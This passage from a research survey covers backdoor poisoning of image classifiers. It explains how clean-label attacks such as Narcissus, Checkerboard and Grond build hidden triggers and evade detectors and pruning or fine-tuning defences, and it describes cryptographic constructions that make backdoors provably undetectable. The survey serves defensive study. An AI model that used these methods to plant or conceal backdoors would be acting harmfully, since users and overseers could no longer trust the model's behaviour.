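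For MNIST digits, which have a dark, even background, Barni and colleagues replaced the stripes with a gentle brightness ramp, and the attack had to alter 20% to 40% of the target digit's training images. With "4" as the target, altering 20% of the fours gave success rates of 23% to 44%, and altering 40% gave 69% to 92%. Below 20%, the attack quickly lost its effect. They estimated that the attack needs ten times the share of altered samples that a mislabelled attack needs.

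### Narcissus and the three photographs

Poisoning much of one class also leaves evidence in the finished model, which a defender could notice by comparing accuracy class by class. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) raised the poisoned share of a CIFAR-10 class to 70% for three older clean-label attacks. All three then succeeded more than 90% of the time, but accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%.

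Narcissus needs far less poison because its trigger pushes a model towards the class that the label names. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public images of the same general kind, adapts it to examples of the target class, and computes a single faint pattern that makes this model more confident in that class. The pattern works like a concentrated version of the features a network uses to recognise the class. Unlike the label-consistent attack, Narcissus does not need data from the other classes, so someone who contributes only their own photographs to a face recogniser could carry it out.

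On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images (0.5% of their class and 0.05% of the whole set) gave a success rate of 97.36%. The label-consistent attack reached 3.21% with the same number of images. On a set of 12,454 photographs of 83 public figures, three poisoned images gave 99.89%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 poisoned images out of 100,000 gave 85.81%. The trigger changed pixel values by at most 16 in the training images, but the attacker tripled that change at test time.

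Neural Cleanse did not flag any class, since the pattern covers the whole image. Fine-pruning lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.1% to 90.8%. Anti-backdoor learning, a defence that sets aside the examples a network learns fastest, isolated 500 images, none of them poisoned. I-BAU, which repeatedly reconstructs possible triggers and trains the model to ignore them, worked better, but its results were erratic. After a while it began to reconstruct recognisable features of the real classes, so removing more of the backdoor also removed features the model needed for its normal task.

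The frequency detector that Zeng had earlier built with Park and others was the defence that worked. It caught every poisoned image, although its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 3% of clean ones, or more than 1,500 in a set the size of CIFAR-10. Smoothing the trigger cut the detection rate to 58.96%, but the smoothed attack had to poison 0.8% of the whole set, 16 times as much as before, for a success rate of 90.3%. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 93.16%, compared with 95.59% for a clean model.

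### Checkerboard, a trigger from a formula

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, also do without the stand-in model and the public images. They derive the trigger before looking at any data, and the attacker then needs only some images of the target class to add it to.

The derivation starts from the idea that a trigger is easy to learn if it differs from the ways in which natural images vary. For a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$, the measure of this difference is

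$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. An attacker without data cannot calculate $\Sigma$. Yang and colleagues replace it with the general observation that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The problem is then to choose a number $g_i$ between $-1$ and $1$ for each pixel so as to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

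with any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Each term of the first sum is largest when one neighbour is $1$ and the other is $-1$. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every horizontal and vertical pair at once, and the only other pattern that does is the same checkerboard with the signs swapped.

This proves that the checkerboard is the best solution to the formula, but not that a network will learn it best. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the checkerboard succeeded 95.72% of the time, compared with 4.15% for a random black-and-white pattern and 33.93% for a checkerboard of two-by-two squares. A pattern computed from the real statistics of all 50,000 training images reached 93.48%, so having no data did not reduce the attacker's success rate.

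| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Share of whole set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 0.1% | 96.39% |
| CelebA, eight classes | 20 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 40% | 0.4% | 83.76% |

The trigger changed pixel values by 10 on the first three datasets and by 16 on ImageNet. Even one poisoned CIFAR-10 image gave a success rate of 74.41%. The ImageNet result looks less impressive because the attack altered 40% of the target class, which few outsiders could do. The attack was weaker on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, where it succeeded 35.77% of the time with 20 images and 53.58% with 100.

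Under the same limits on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured success rates below 1% for SIG, the label-consistent attack and Narcissus. Narcissus's published rate is 97.36%, and part of the gap arises because they used a fainter trigger and did not triple its strength at test time. These differences don't explain the whole gap, because Narcissus reached only 50.1% when they gave it 500 images and its published settings. In that test, SIG reached 92.5% and the label-consistent attack 23.12%. The rankings of these attacks evidently depend on who runs the tests, and the older, simpler SIG can beat its more elaborate successors when it has enough images.

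None of the 19 existing defences the team tried reliably removed or detected the backdoor. Neural Cleanse gave the CIFAR-10 model a score of 0.96, below its threshold of 2. PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed for clean-label attacks, found 5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones.

Ordinary image processing did much better. JPEG compression at quality 85 cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.64%, with clean accuracy at 92.41%. Deleting some of the highest frequencies lowered the success rate to 0.55% without reducing accuracy. The attacker can respond with a coarser pattern of two-by-two squares and 100 poisoned images instead of 20. This version succeeded 47.91% of the time against the same frequency filter, or 92.61% with the trigger doubled at test time.

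### Poison in generated images

People who have few training images can add more with an image generator. Older clean-label attacks assume real photographs and work less well on generated ones. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that the average success rate of COMBAT, a 2024 attack, fell from 22.7% on real images to 7.86% on generated ones. They attribute the drop to a problem Turner and colleagues had identified, that the image content remains too easy to classify. On one ImageNet subset with the trigger added, a clean model's average confidence in the true class was 0.33 for real images and 0.45 for generated ones. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because on a set of pet images the figures were 0.29 and 0.30.

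The InvLBA attack works inside the image generator, Stable Diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise from a compressed representation in many small steps. InvLBA applies a learned change to this representation partway through, and the remaining steps blend the change into the image. The attacker must control the generation process. In the main tests, the attacker also needs a stand-in model of the same type as the victim's.

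The poison made up 20% of the target class, counting both real and generated images. On the small version of CIFAR-10, that is 100 of the 500 images in the class and 2% of the whole set. The success rate averaged 71.74% over six datasets, ranging from 98.27% on this dataset to 39.91% on one covering 196 car models, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Xiang and colleagues tested only two automated defences. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets they tried. DataElixir, which cleans training images by passing them through a diffusion model, lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points but left it above 50%. The team also asked 20 people to pick the poisoned image out of five. The participants were wrong 80.22% of the time, close to the 80% expected from random guessing.

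### Whether the poison still stands out

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) repeats the usual view that clean-label attacks are harder to detect but need more poisoned data. They are harder to detect for a person reading labels, but this is less certain for a program that examines feature space. Narcissus and Checkerboard have weakened the claim that clean-label attacks need more poisoned data.

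Some correctly labelled poisoned images are easy to detect in a model's feature space. *HaS-Nets* (2020) describes the interpolated images of the label-consistent attack as having "highly inconsistent latent representations" even though they look harmless. Its defence cut that attack's success rate from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the target class poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that a nearest-neighbour check found more than 99% of the poisoned images from two other clean-label attacks. Those attacks move an image towards a different class in feature space. Guo and colleagues point out that, in one of them, the image's neighbours then have a different label, which makes the image detectable.

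Attacks that leave the content intact don't have this weakness. A mislabelled dog brings a dog's features into the "cat" class along with the trigger, but a cat with a faint pattern added still has a cat's features. Spectral signatures found none of Checkerboard's poisoned images on CIFAR-10. There may simply have been too few to detect, since at 0.4% of the class the method's guarantee requires a separation of about 39 standard deviations. But on the ImageNet subset, where 40% of the class was poisoned and the guarantee requires only about 4 standard deviations, the method again found none and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean images. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a similar failure for a different clean-label attack.

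These attacks are also hard to detect by examining the finished model. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested several ways of identifying the target class without knowing the type of attack, and none was reliable when the labels were correct. One adjustment exposed Narcissus, but the adjusted method no longer worked on mislabelled attacks and made clean models look more suspicious than backdoored ones.

*HalluProbe* (2026) suggests checking inputs as they arrive instead. One reason to try this is that Narcissus and the label-consistent attack both use a stronger trigger at test time than in the training images. STRIP may not be the right tool, though, because its entropy scores were similar for clean and triggered inputs in the positive-trigger experiments.

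## Hiding the backdoor in the model's features and weights

Spectral signatures and activation clustering find poisoned images only if those images form a separate group in feature space. Nearly every early attack met this condition, even with triggers that people cannot see, and defenders came to treat it as a general property of backdoors. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who can only poison data can often keep the poisoned images from forming a separate group. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) argued in effect that defenders should look at the weights instead, and then introduced an attack that is hard to find there too.

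### Why poisoned images form a cluster

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for why poisoned images stand apart from clean ones. The first, which is also the idea behind spectral signatures, is that a patch strong enough to override the rest of the picture also makes the poisoned images distinctive. The second is that the network learns the backdoor and ordinary classification as unrelated tasks. If the attacker labels patched dogs "cat", the network can learn the rule "patch means cat" without using anything it has learned about cats, so training doesn't push it to represent patched dogs and real cats similarly.

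They measure the gap with the silhouette score. For one image, let $a$ be its average distance in feature space from the images in its own group (poisoned or clean) and $b$ its average distance from the other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over the target class. An image at distance 3 from its own group and 5 from the other scores $(5-3)/5 = 0.4$. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.47 and five other attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.44. The lowest score belonged to the blended Hello Kitty picture from 2017. Sample-specific noise, which is much harder to see, scored 0.39, so hiding the trigger from people did little to hide it from a program that examines features.

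### Removing the cluster during training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, had already removed the cluster, but their attacker controls training. The attacker adds a second network, a discriminator, which looks at the classifier's features and guesses whether the image contains the trigger. The classifier's weights are then chosen to minimise

$$L(f(x), y) - \lambda\, L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))$$

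$H(x)$ is the features of image $x$, $D$ is the discriminator's prediction, and $B(x)$ is 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one. The first term is the usual loss on the attacker's labels. The second lowers the total loss when the discriminator predicts poorly, so training makes the features of triggered and clean images more similar.

Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of all training images. On CIFAR-10, filtering the data with spectral signatures and retraining left an ordinary backdoor with a success rate of 1.5%. When the filter used the features of a model trained against the discriminator, it missed 47% of the poisoned images, and the backdoor's success rate after retraining was 97.3%. With activation clustering as the filter, the success rates after retraining were 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor and 96.2% for the one trained against the discriminator.

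In these tests, the defender uses the attacker's model to search the data. A victim with the same data could train a new model on it in the usual way, and the cluster should then reappear, as it did in the ordinary backdoored model. The attack therefore mainly threatens people who rely on a model someone else trained.

### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker only alters data, and the victim trains from scratch. Their main idea is to leave the correct label on some triggered images. The training set then contains the trigger on a dog labelled "cat" and also on a dog labelled "dog", so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. To fit both examples, the network has to use the rest of the picture too, and the features of triggered images become a mixture of trigger and content. WaNet's noise mode also uses altered images with correct labels,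 though for a different purpose.

Labelling some triggered images correctly makes the poisoned images cluster less, but it also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker trains the network on triggers that are weaker and more varied than the one used in the attack. Adaptive-Blend adds random pieces of a faint Hello Kitty picture to the training images and the whole picture, slightly stronger, to the test images. Adaptive-Patch adds one of several semi-transparent patches to each poisoned training image, and the attacker later uses two of them at full strength. The stronger trigger outweighs what the network learned from the correctly labelled examples. Varying the training triggers also scatters the poisoned images in feature space, so they are less likely to form a compact group.

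On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch each added the trigger to 150 images, or 0.3% of the training set, and mislabelled them. Adaptive-Blend also added the trigger to another 150 images without changing their labels, and Adaptive-Patch did the same to another 300. Both are still dirty-label attacks because they mislabel some images.

The team tested four detectors that look for clusters. SCAn checks statistically whether the features of a class fit two groups better than one. SPECTRE improves on spectral signatures by first estimating what clean features look like, using statistics that a few outliers barely affect. The last four columns of the table give the share of mislabelled images that each detector removed.

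| Attack | Success rate without a defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the 92.0% for a model trained on unpoisoned data. Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8% after retraining on data filtered by SPECTRE.

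The zeros for activation clustering and SCAn are weaker evidence than they look, because both detectors also missed the ordinary blended images when there were 150 of them. With 300, they found 85.3% and 94.7% respectively. SPECTRE is a better comparison because it removed almost all of the ordinary blended images but very few of the adaptive ones. It also removed 94.7% of the poison when the attacker used Adaptive-Patch's patches without the correctly labelled examples.

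Adaptive-Blend needs both correctly labelled images and different triggers for training and testing. Without the correctly labelled images, its success rate was 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. With 200 of them, SPECTRE removed none, and the success rate was 74.1%. With 450, the success rate fell to 56.5%. When the training and test triggers were the same, the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time, and SPECTRE found 28.0% of the poison.

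### What still worked against the adaptive attacks

The attacker also has to keep the amount of poison small. As the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000, the trigger appeared so regularly in the data that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway, and detection improved.

The results also varied with the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an older network design, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's mislabelled images and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's, along with about 4% of the clean ones. On German road signs they removed 43.0% and 74.4%, but also 18% and 25% of the clean images. Even on the main CIFAR-10 model, the team could partly separate poisoned from clean images by drawing the best dividing line with full knowledge of which were poisoned. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, but the result suggests that better detectors may be possible.

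Adaptive-Patch remained vulnerable to defences that don't look for clusters. Neural Cleanse recovered enough of the trigger to cut the attack's success rate to 2.2%, and STRIP flagged 99.9% of the triggered test inputs. Using a weaker pair of patches reduced STRIP's detection rate to 35%, but also reduced the attack's success rate to 59.7%. Adaptive-Blend did better, as expected of a faint trigger that covers the whole image. Its success rate after Neural Cleanse was 72.4%, and STRIP caught 7.4% of its triggered inputs.

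A defender can also change the training process. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) introduced confusion training, which mixes the suspect data with clean images that carry random labels. The random labels destroy what the network has learned about real objects, but they don't affect the link between trigger and target class, because none of the clean images contains the trigger. The defender then suspects any training image whose label the network still predicts.

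Xu and Koffas ran this defence on Adaptive-Patch. With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset, it found 494 of them and wrongly flagged 570 of the 49,500 clean images. With 150 poisoned images, the number of mislabelled images in the original experiments, it found 86 and wrongly flagged 3,825 clean ones. Small amounts of poison are therefore hard to find, even for a defender who controls training.

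### Finding the backdoor in the weights

Wherever an attacker hides the trigger, the finished model must contain weights that respond to it. Xu and Koffas measured this response with a quantity called trigger-activated change. For neuron $k$ it is

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\| f_k(x) - f_k(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2$$

where $D$ is a small set of clean images, $\tilde{x}$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, and $f_k$ is the neuron's output. ("Neuron" here means a channel, the grid of values that one filter produces as it slides over the image.) A neuron that ignores the trigger has a value near zero.

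In the backdoored models, a few neurons had far higher values than the rest. Xu and Koffas deleted the most responsive neurons from models with ten different backdoors. For each backdoor, they found a cut-off that removed it and kept clean accuracy high. A real defender cannot do this, because the calculation requires the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) proposes a substitute for this calculation. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest shift in the features that makes the model choose that class, and suspects the class with an unusually small shift. Neural Cleanse applies the same reasoning to pixels.

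Other defences look for the prominent neurons indirectly. **Adversarial neuron pruning** makes small changes to the weights instead of the images. The defender uses a few clean images to search for the changes that most damage the model's predictions. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to activate the backdoor, so the model assigns clean images to the target class. The defender then deletes the neurons that are most sensitive to these changes.

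**Channel Lipschitz pruning** doesn't need any images. A Lipschitz constant limits how strongly a function can amplify a change in its input. If it is 4, an input change of size 1 can change the output by at most 4. A neuron that turns a faint trigger into a decisive signal should have a high limit. The defender calculates an upper bound $\sigma_k$ from each neuron's weights and deletes the neuron if

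$$\sigma_k > \mu + u s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer and $u$ sets how strict the test is. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and $u$ is 3, the defender deletes every neuron with a bound above 3.5. An attacker who controls training can calculate the same threshold.

**Sharpness-aware fine-tuning**, or FT-SAM, keeps all the neurons and trains the model further on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails because the model already handles clean images well, so the loss is low and the weights barely move. FT-SAM instead minimises

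$$\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

This is the loss at the worst point within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\theta$. It is higher than the loss at $\theta$, so it leads to larger corrections, which mainly reduce unusually large weights. These weights tend to belong to the neurons that respond to the trigger.

### Twelve attacks against the weight-based defences

Xu and Koffas collected 12 attacks and 17 defences. They tested only nine of the defences, four that prune neurons and five that fine-tune the model, against all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. They tested the other eight, mostly detectors, against the team's own attack, Grond, and at most three older ones. The defender usually had clean images amounting to 1% of the training set, and by default 5% of the whole set was poisoned. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after three of the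 defences.

| Attack | How it works | No defence | Neuron pruning | Lipschitz pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 100% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 99.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| IAD | Different pattern for each image | 97.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| AdvDoor | Adversarial pattern | 100% | 28.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
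| BppAttack | Reduced colour depth | 99.9% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Label-consistent | Patch, correct labels | 100% | 24.4% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Narcissus | Class-like pattern, correct labels | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 24.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Some triggered images keep their labels | 99.7% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 22.4% |
| SSDT | Works on chosen source classes only | 90.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| DFST | Changed image style | 100% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
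| DFBA | Direct edits to the weights | 100% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Grond | Backdoor spread over many neurons | 98.0% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM lowered the success rate of all 12 older attacks to 24% or less and reduced clean accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Attacks with triggers that people can hardly see did especially badly. After the four pruning defences, WaNet's average success rate was 2.6%, compared with 33.9% for the plain BadNets patch. Xu and Koffas suggest that an attack that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger reaction inside the network, which makes the responsible neurons easier to find.

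Adaptive-Blend resisted defenses better than most attacks. Only one pruning method brought its success rate below 60%, Xu and Koffas's threshold for a defeated attack, and that method also cut clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. Fine-tuning was more effective. One fine-tuning method, which forces the model's features away from their old values, lowered the success rate to 1.2% and kept clean accuracy at 90.9%. Another, FT-SAM, lowered the success rate to 22.4%, which also counts as a defeat but might be enough for an attacker who can try several images.

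The comparison also used far more poison than Qi and colleagues recommend for Adaptive-Blend. A rate of 5% is 2,500 images, and they had already found the attack easier to detect at 1,000. The experiment therefore shows that the weights can expose a heavily poisoned version of the attack, but not how well these defences work against the original version.

The team tested eight of the older attacks against three defences on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They also used a newer type of network, so the dataset was not the only difference. I-BAU is the trigger-reconstructing defence that gave erratic results against Narcissus.

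| Attack | No defence | FT-SAM | I-BAU | Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.0% | 2.2% | 26.1% | 64.9% |
| Blend | 95.6% | 0.4% | 30.8% | 23.4% |
| WaNet | 100% | 0.7% | 47.3% | 99.8% |
| IAD | 100% | 0.7% | 15.2% | 84.5% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 98.9% | 61.3% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 92.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Narcissus | 81.3% | 83.4% | 56.2% | 86.4% |
| SSDT | 100% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 94.0% |
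| Grond | 94.1% | 95.1% | 87.8% | 93.8% |

The conclusion from CIFAR-10 doesn't fully generalise. AdvDoor survived all three defences, FT-SAM did nothing against Narcissus, and Lipschitz pruning had almost no effect on WaNet. AdvDoor and Narcissus both use patterns that push a model towards the target class, so their triggers may rely on neurons that the model also needs for clean images. In a 2025 review of 183 papers on defences, Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Many published success rates may therefore overstate how well defences work on larger problems.

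### Grond

Grond is a supply-chain attack. Its trigger is a faint pattern computed to resemble the target class, much as in Narcissus, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. During training, the attacker regularly applies a test like the one in Lipschitz pruning and weakens the neurons that stand out, so the network has to recognise the trigger with many neurons that each contribute a little.

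None of the nine pruning and fine-tuning defences brought Grond's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 80% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the whole set (half of the target class). At 0.5% of the whole set, the lowest rate was 76.9%. Xu and Koffas also tried deleting the neurons that reacted most to the real trigger, and this time clean accuracy fell as well. Grond's resistance comes from the toning-down. On one of the newer networks, FT-SAM cut the success rate to 2.4% without it but only to 92.0% with it.

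Detectors also did badly against Grond. The team trained 20 backdoored models at each of three poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse flagged five of the 20 at the highest rate and one at the lowest. Two detectors that reconstruct triggers in other ways, FeatureRE and Unicorn, flagged none. IBD-PSC, which checks inputs as they arrive, caught every BadNets input but no Grond input.

Several of the experiments did weaken Grond, however:

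- On DenseNet121, another common network design, FT-SAM lowered the success rate from 81.1% to 16.9%.
- On VGG-16, I-BAU lowered it from 95.3% to 14.5% when the attacker had computed the trigger on a different type of network. When the attacker used VGG-16 for both, the rate stayed at 76.5%.
- On a small InceptionNeXt network, a trigger computed on a different type of network dropped from 91.8% to 2.2% under FT-SAM. One computed on the same type kept a rate of 90.1%.
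- Confusion training found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images at a rate of 5% of the whole set, but only 90 of 250 at 0.5%.

Grond's resistance thus depends on the network and on how closely the attacker's stand-in model matches it. A supply-chain attacker normally knows which network they are delivering, so they can avoid a mismatch. The result for confusion training has little practical value against such an attacker because the victim never sees the training images.

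For the same reason, the correct labels are there to make the backdoor harder to remove, not to deceive a reviewer. At a poisoning rate of 5%, FT-SAM reduced the success rate of a mislabelled version of Grond from 100% to 0%. The results were erratic, though, since the mislabelled version kept a success rate of 99.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

Xu and Koffas also tried to get the same effect by poisoning only the data. They left out the toning-down and added some triggered images to the other classes, which resembles the method of Qi and colleagues. The best version succeeded 90.8% of the time without a defence, but only 5.8% of the time after Lipschitz pruning. In these experiments, hiding the backdoor in the weights required control of training.

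### Tests from 2026

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks by the traces they leave in the image, the features and the weights. BppAttack left the smallest traces in the image, Adaptive-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights, with a rank correlation of about −0.28 within each dataset.

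Small traces can also mean that the backdoor hardly works. With 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned, Adaptive-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and less than 1% on two ImageNet subsets. Tajalli and colleagues warn against calling such results stealthy. Adaptive-Blend's success also depends on the experimental set-up. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 53.9% on CIFAR-10, while the earlier comparison had reported 99.7%.

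Grond performed worse than in the original paper. At the higher of two poisoning rates, it succeeded 92.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, 76.3% on Tiny ImageNet, 60.2% on Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) and 58.7% on CIFAR-100. At the lower rate, it succeeded 1.8% of the time on Imagenette. Hiding the backdoor in the image and the weights also did less to hide it in the features than Grond's designers had expected. At the 5% rate on CIFAR-10, its silhouette score was 0.44, not far below the 0.51 for BadNets, so there was still a cluster that a defender with the training data could look for.

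On CIFAR-10, the highest Lipschitz bound in Grond's model was 3.60, compared with 6.09 in a clean model. A defender could therefore look for models whose neurons have unusually even bounds, as well as for individual neurons with unusually high ones. But the difference was absent on Tiny ImageNet, and some harmless training methods might also produce it.

A defence can also work on one training run of a model and fail on another. *TARE* (2026) tested eight defences on eight separately trained models with the ordinary blended trigger. Adversarial neuron pruning met the paper's standard on six models and I-BAU on five. Plain fine-tuning failed on all eight, leaving an average attack success rate of 87.5%. Anti-backdoor learning, which needs the poisoned training data, worked on all eight. A single figure, such as the 0.3% for neuron pruning against Blend in the CIFAR-10 comparison, can therefore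 make a defence look more reliable than it is.

People who train their own models can also use the shortcut that Qi and colleagues described. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a branch to the network that is meant to absorb easy rules such as "patch means cat" early in training. The paper tests this defence against an attacker who knows about the branch and optimises the trigger to keep poisoned images out of it. The branch still absorbed those images, and the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 94.16%.

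A victim who receives only a finished model cannot use this defence. They can still fine-tune the model, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) shows that the results can vary widely when the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights. Twenty passes through a small clean dataset lowered the attack's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% on a road-sign model, but left it at 99% or more on two CIFAR-10 models.

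## Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

The attacks described so far evade particular detectors, and a better detector might still find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for backdoors that no practical detector could find, including detectors not yet invented, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They borrowed the method of cryptography, which is to prove that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard for any computer.

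In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest company could still sell applicants a secret way to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan. The company is a supply-chain attacker, and it may compute a different trigger for each application.

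### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a model $h$, with a dishonest one, which returns a model $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that $\tilde{h}$ classifies it differently. A test $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

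$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of honest ones has a difference of 0, so it cannot tell them apart. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter $n$, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$.

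Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box undetectability also covers tests that use the weights and training data. It is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, anyone with the weights can also run every query-based test.

The definition also restricts the attacker, who must keep the backdoored model about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

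### A trigger that contains a signature

The black-box construction adds a hidden check to an existing model. When an input passes the check, the added circuit replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. In a simplified version, the attacker divides the input values into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An input passes if every group has an odd number of non-negative values where its bit is 1 and an even number where its bit is 0. If the secret bits are random, an input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, which is less than one in $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. The attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

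Anyone who reads the weights of this simplified version can find the secret bits and use the backdoor. A digital signature solves this problem. The attacker holds a private key for signing messages, and the model contains only the public key for checking signatures, which is no help in producing them. The model reads each input as some content $w$, a bit $y$ for the answer the attacker wants, and a string $\sigma$ where a signature might be:

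$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any training procedure, assuming that secure signatures exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Even a tester with the weights cannot find an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ disagree, so trigger inversion cannot recover this trigger. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

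A tester with the weights might still recognise the signature-checking circuit, which the construction does not disguise. The team shows, however, that a network can check certain signatures in four layers, so the circuit need not make a deep network deeper.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. The signature check gives the same output on every ordinary input, so small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, and training does not change them. The team also proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that training does not change it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the other two keep the output the same. A user who tried to fine-tune this network would notice that its weights did not change, which should make them suspicious.

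### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction holds up even when the tester has the weights, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Honest training draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then adjusts only the weights $w_i$.

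The attacker picks a secret vector $\omega$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each product $g_i \cdot \omega$ lies almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. The trigger is $\omega$ itself, added to the input. It shifts the quantity inside each cosine by $k + \tfrac{1}{2}$ for some whole number $k$, and

$$\cos\big(2\pi(a + k + \tfrac{1}{2})\big) = -\cos(2\pi a)$$

For example, $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1)$ is about 0.81, and a shift of 3.5 turns it into $\cos(2\pi \times 3.6)$, or about −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, whatever weights training produced. The proof requires only that the original input is not extremely close to the boundary between the classes.

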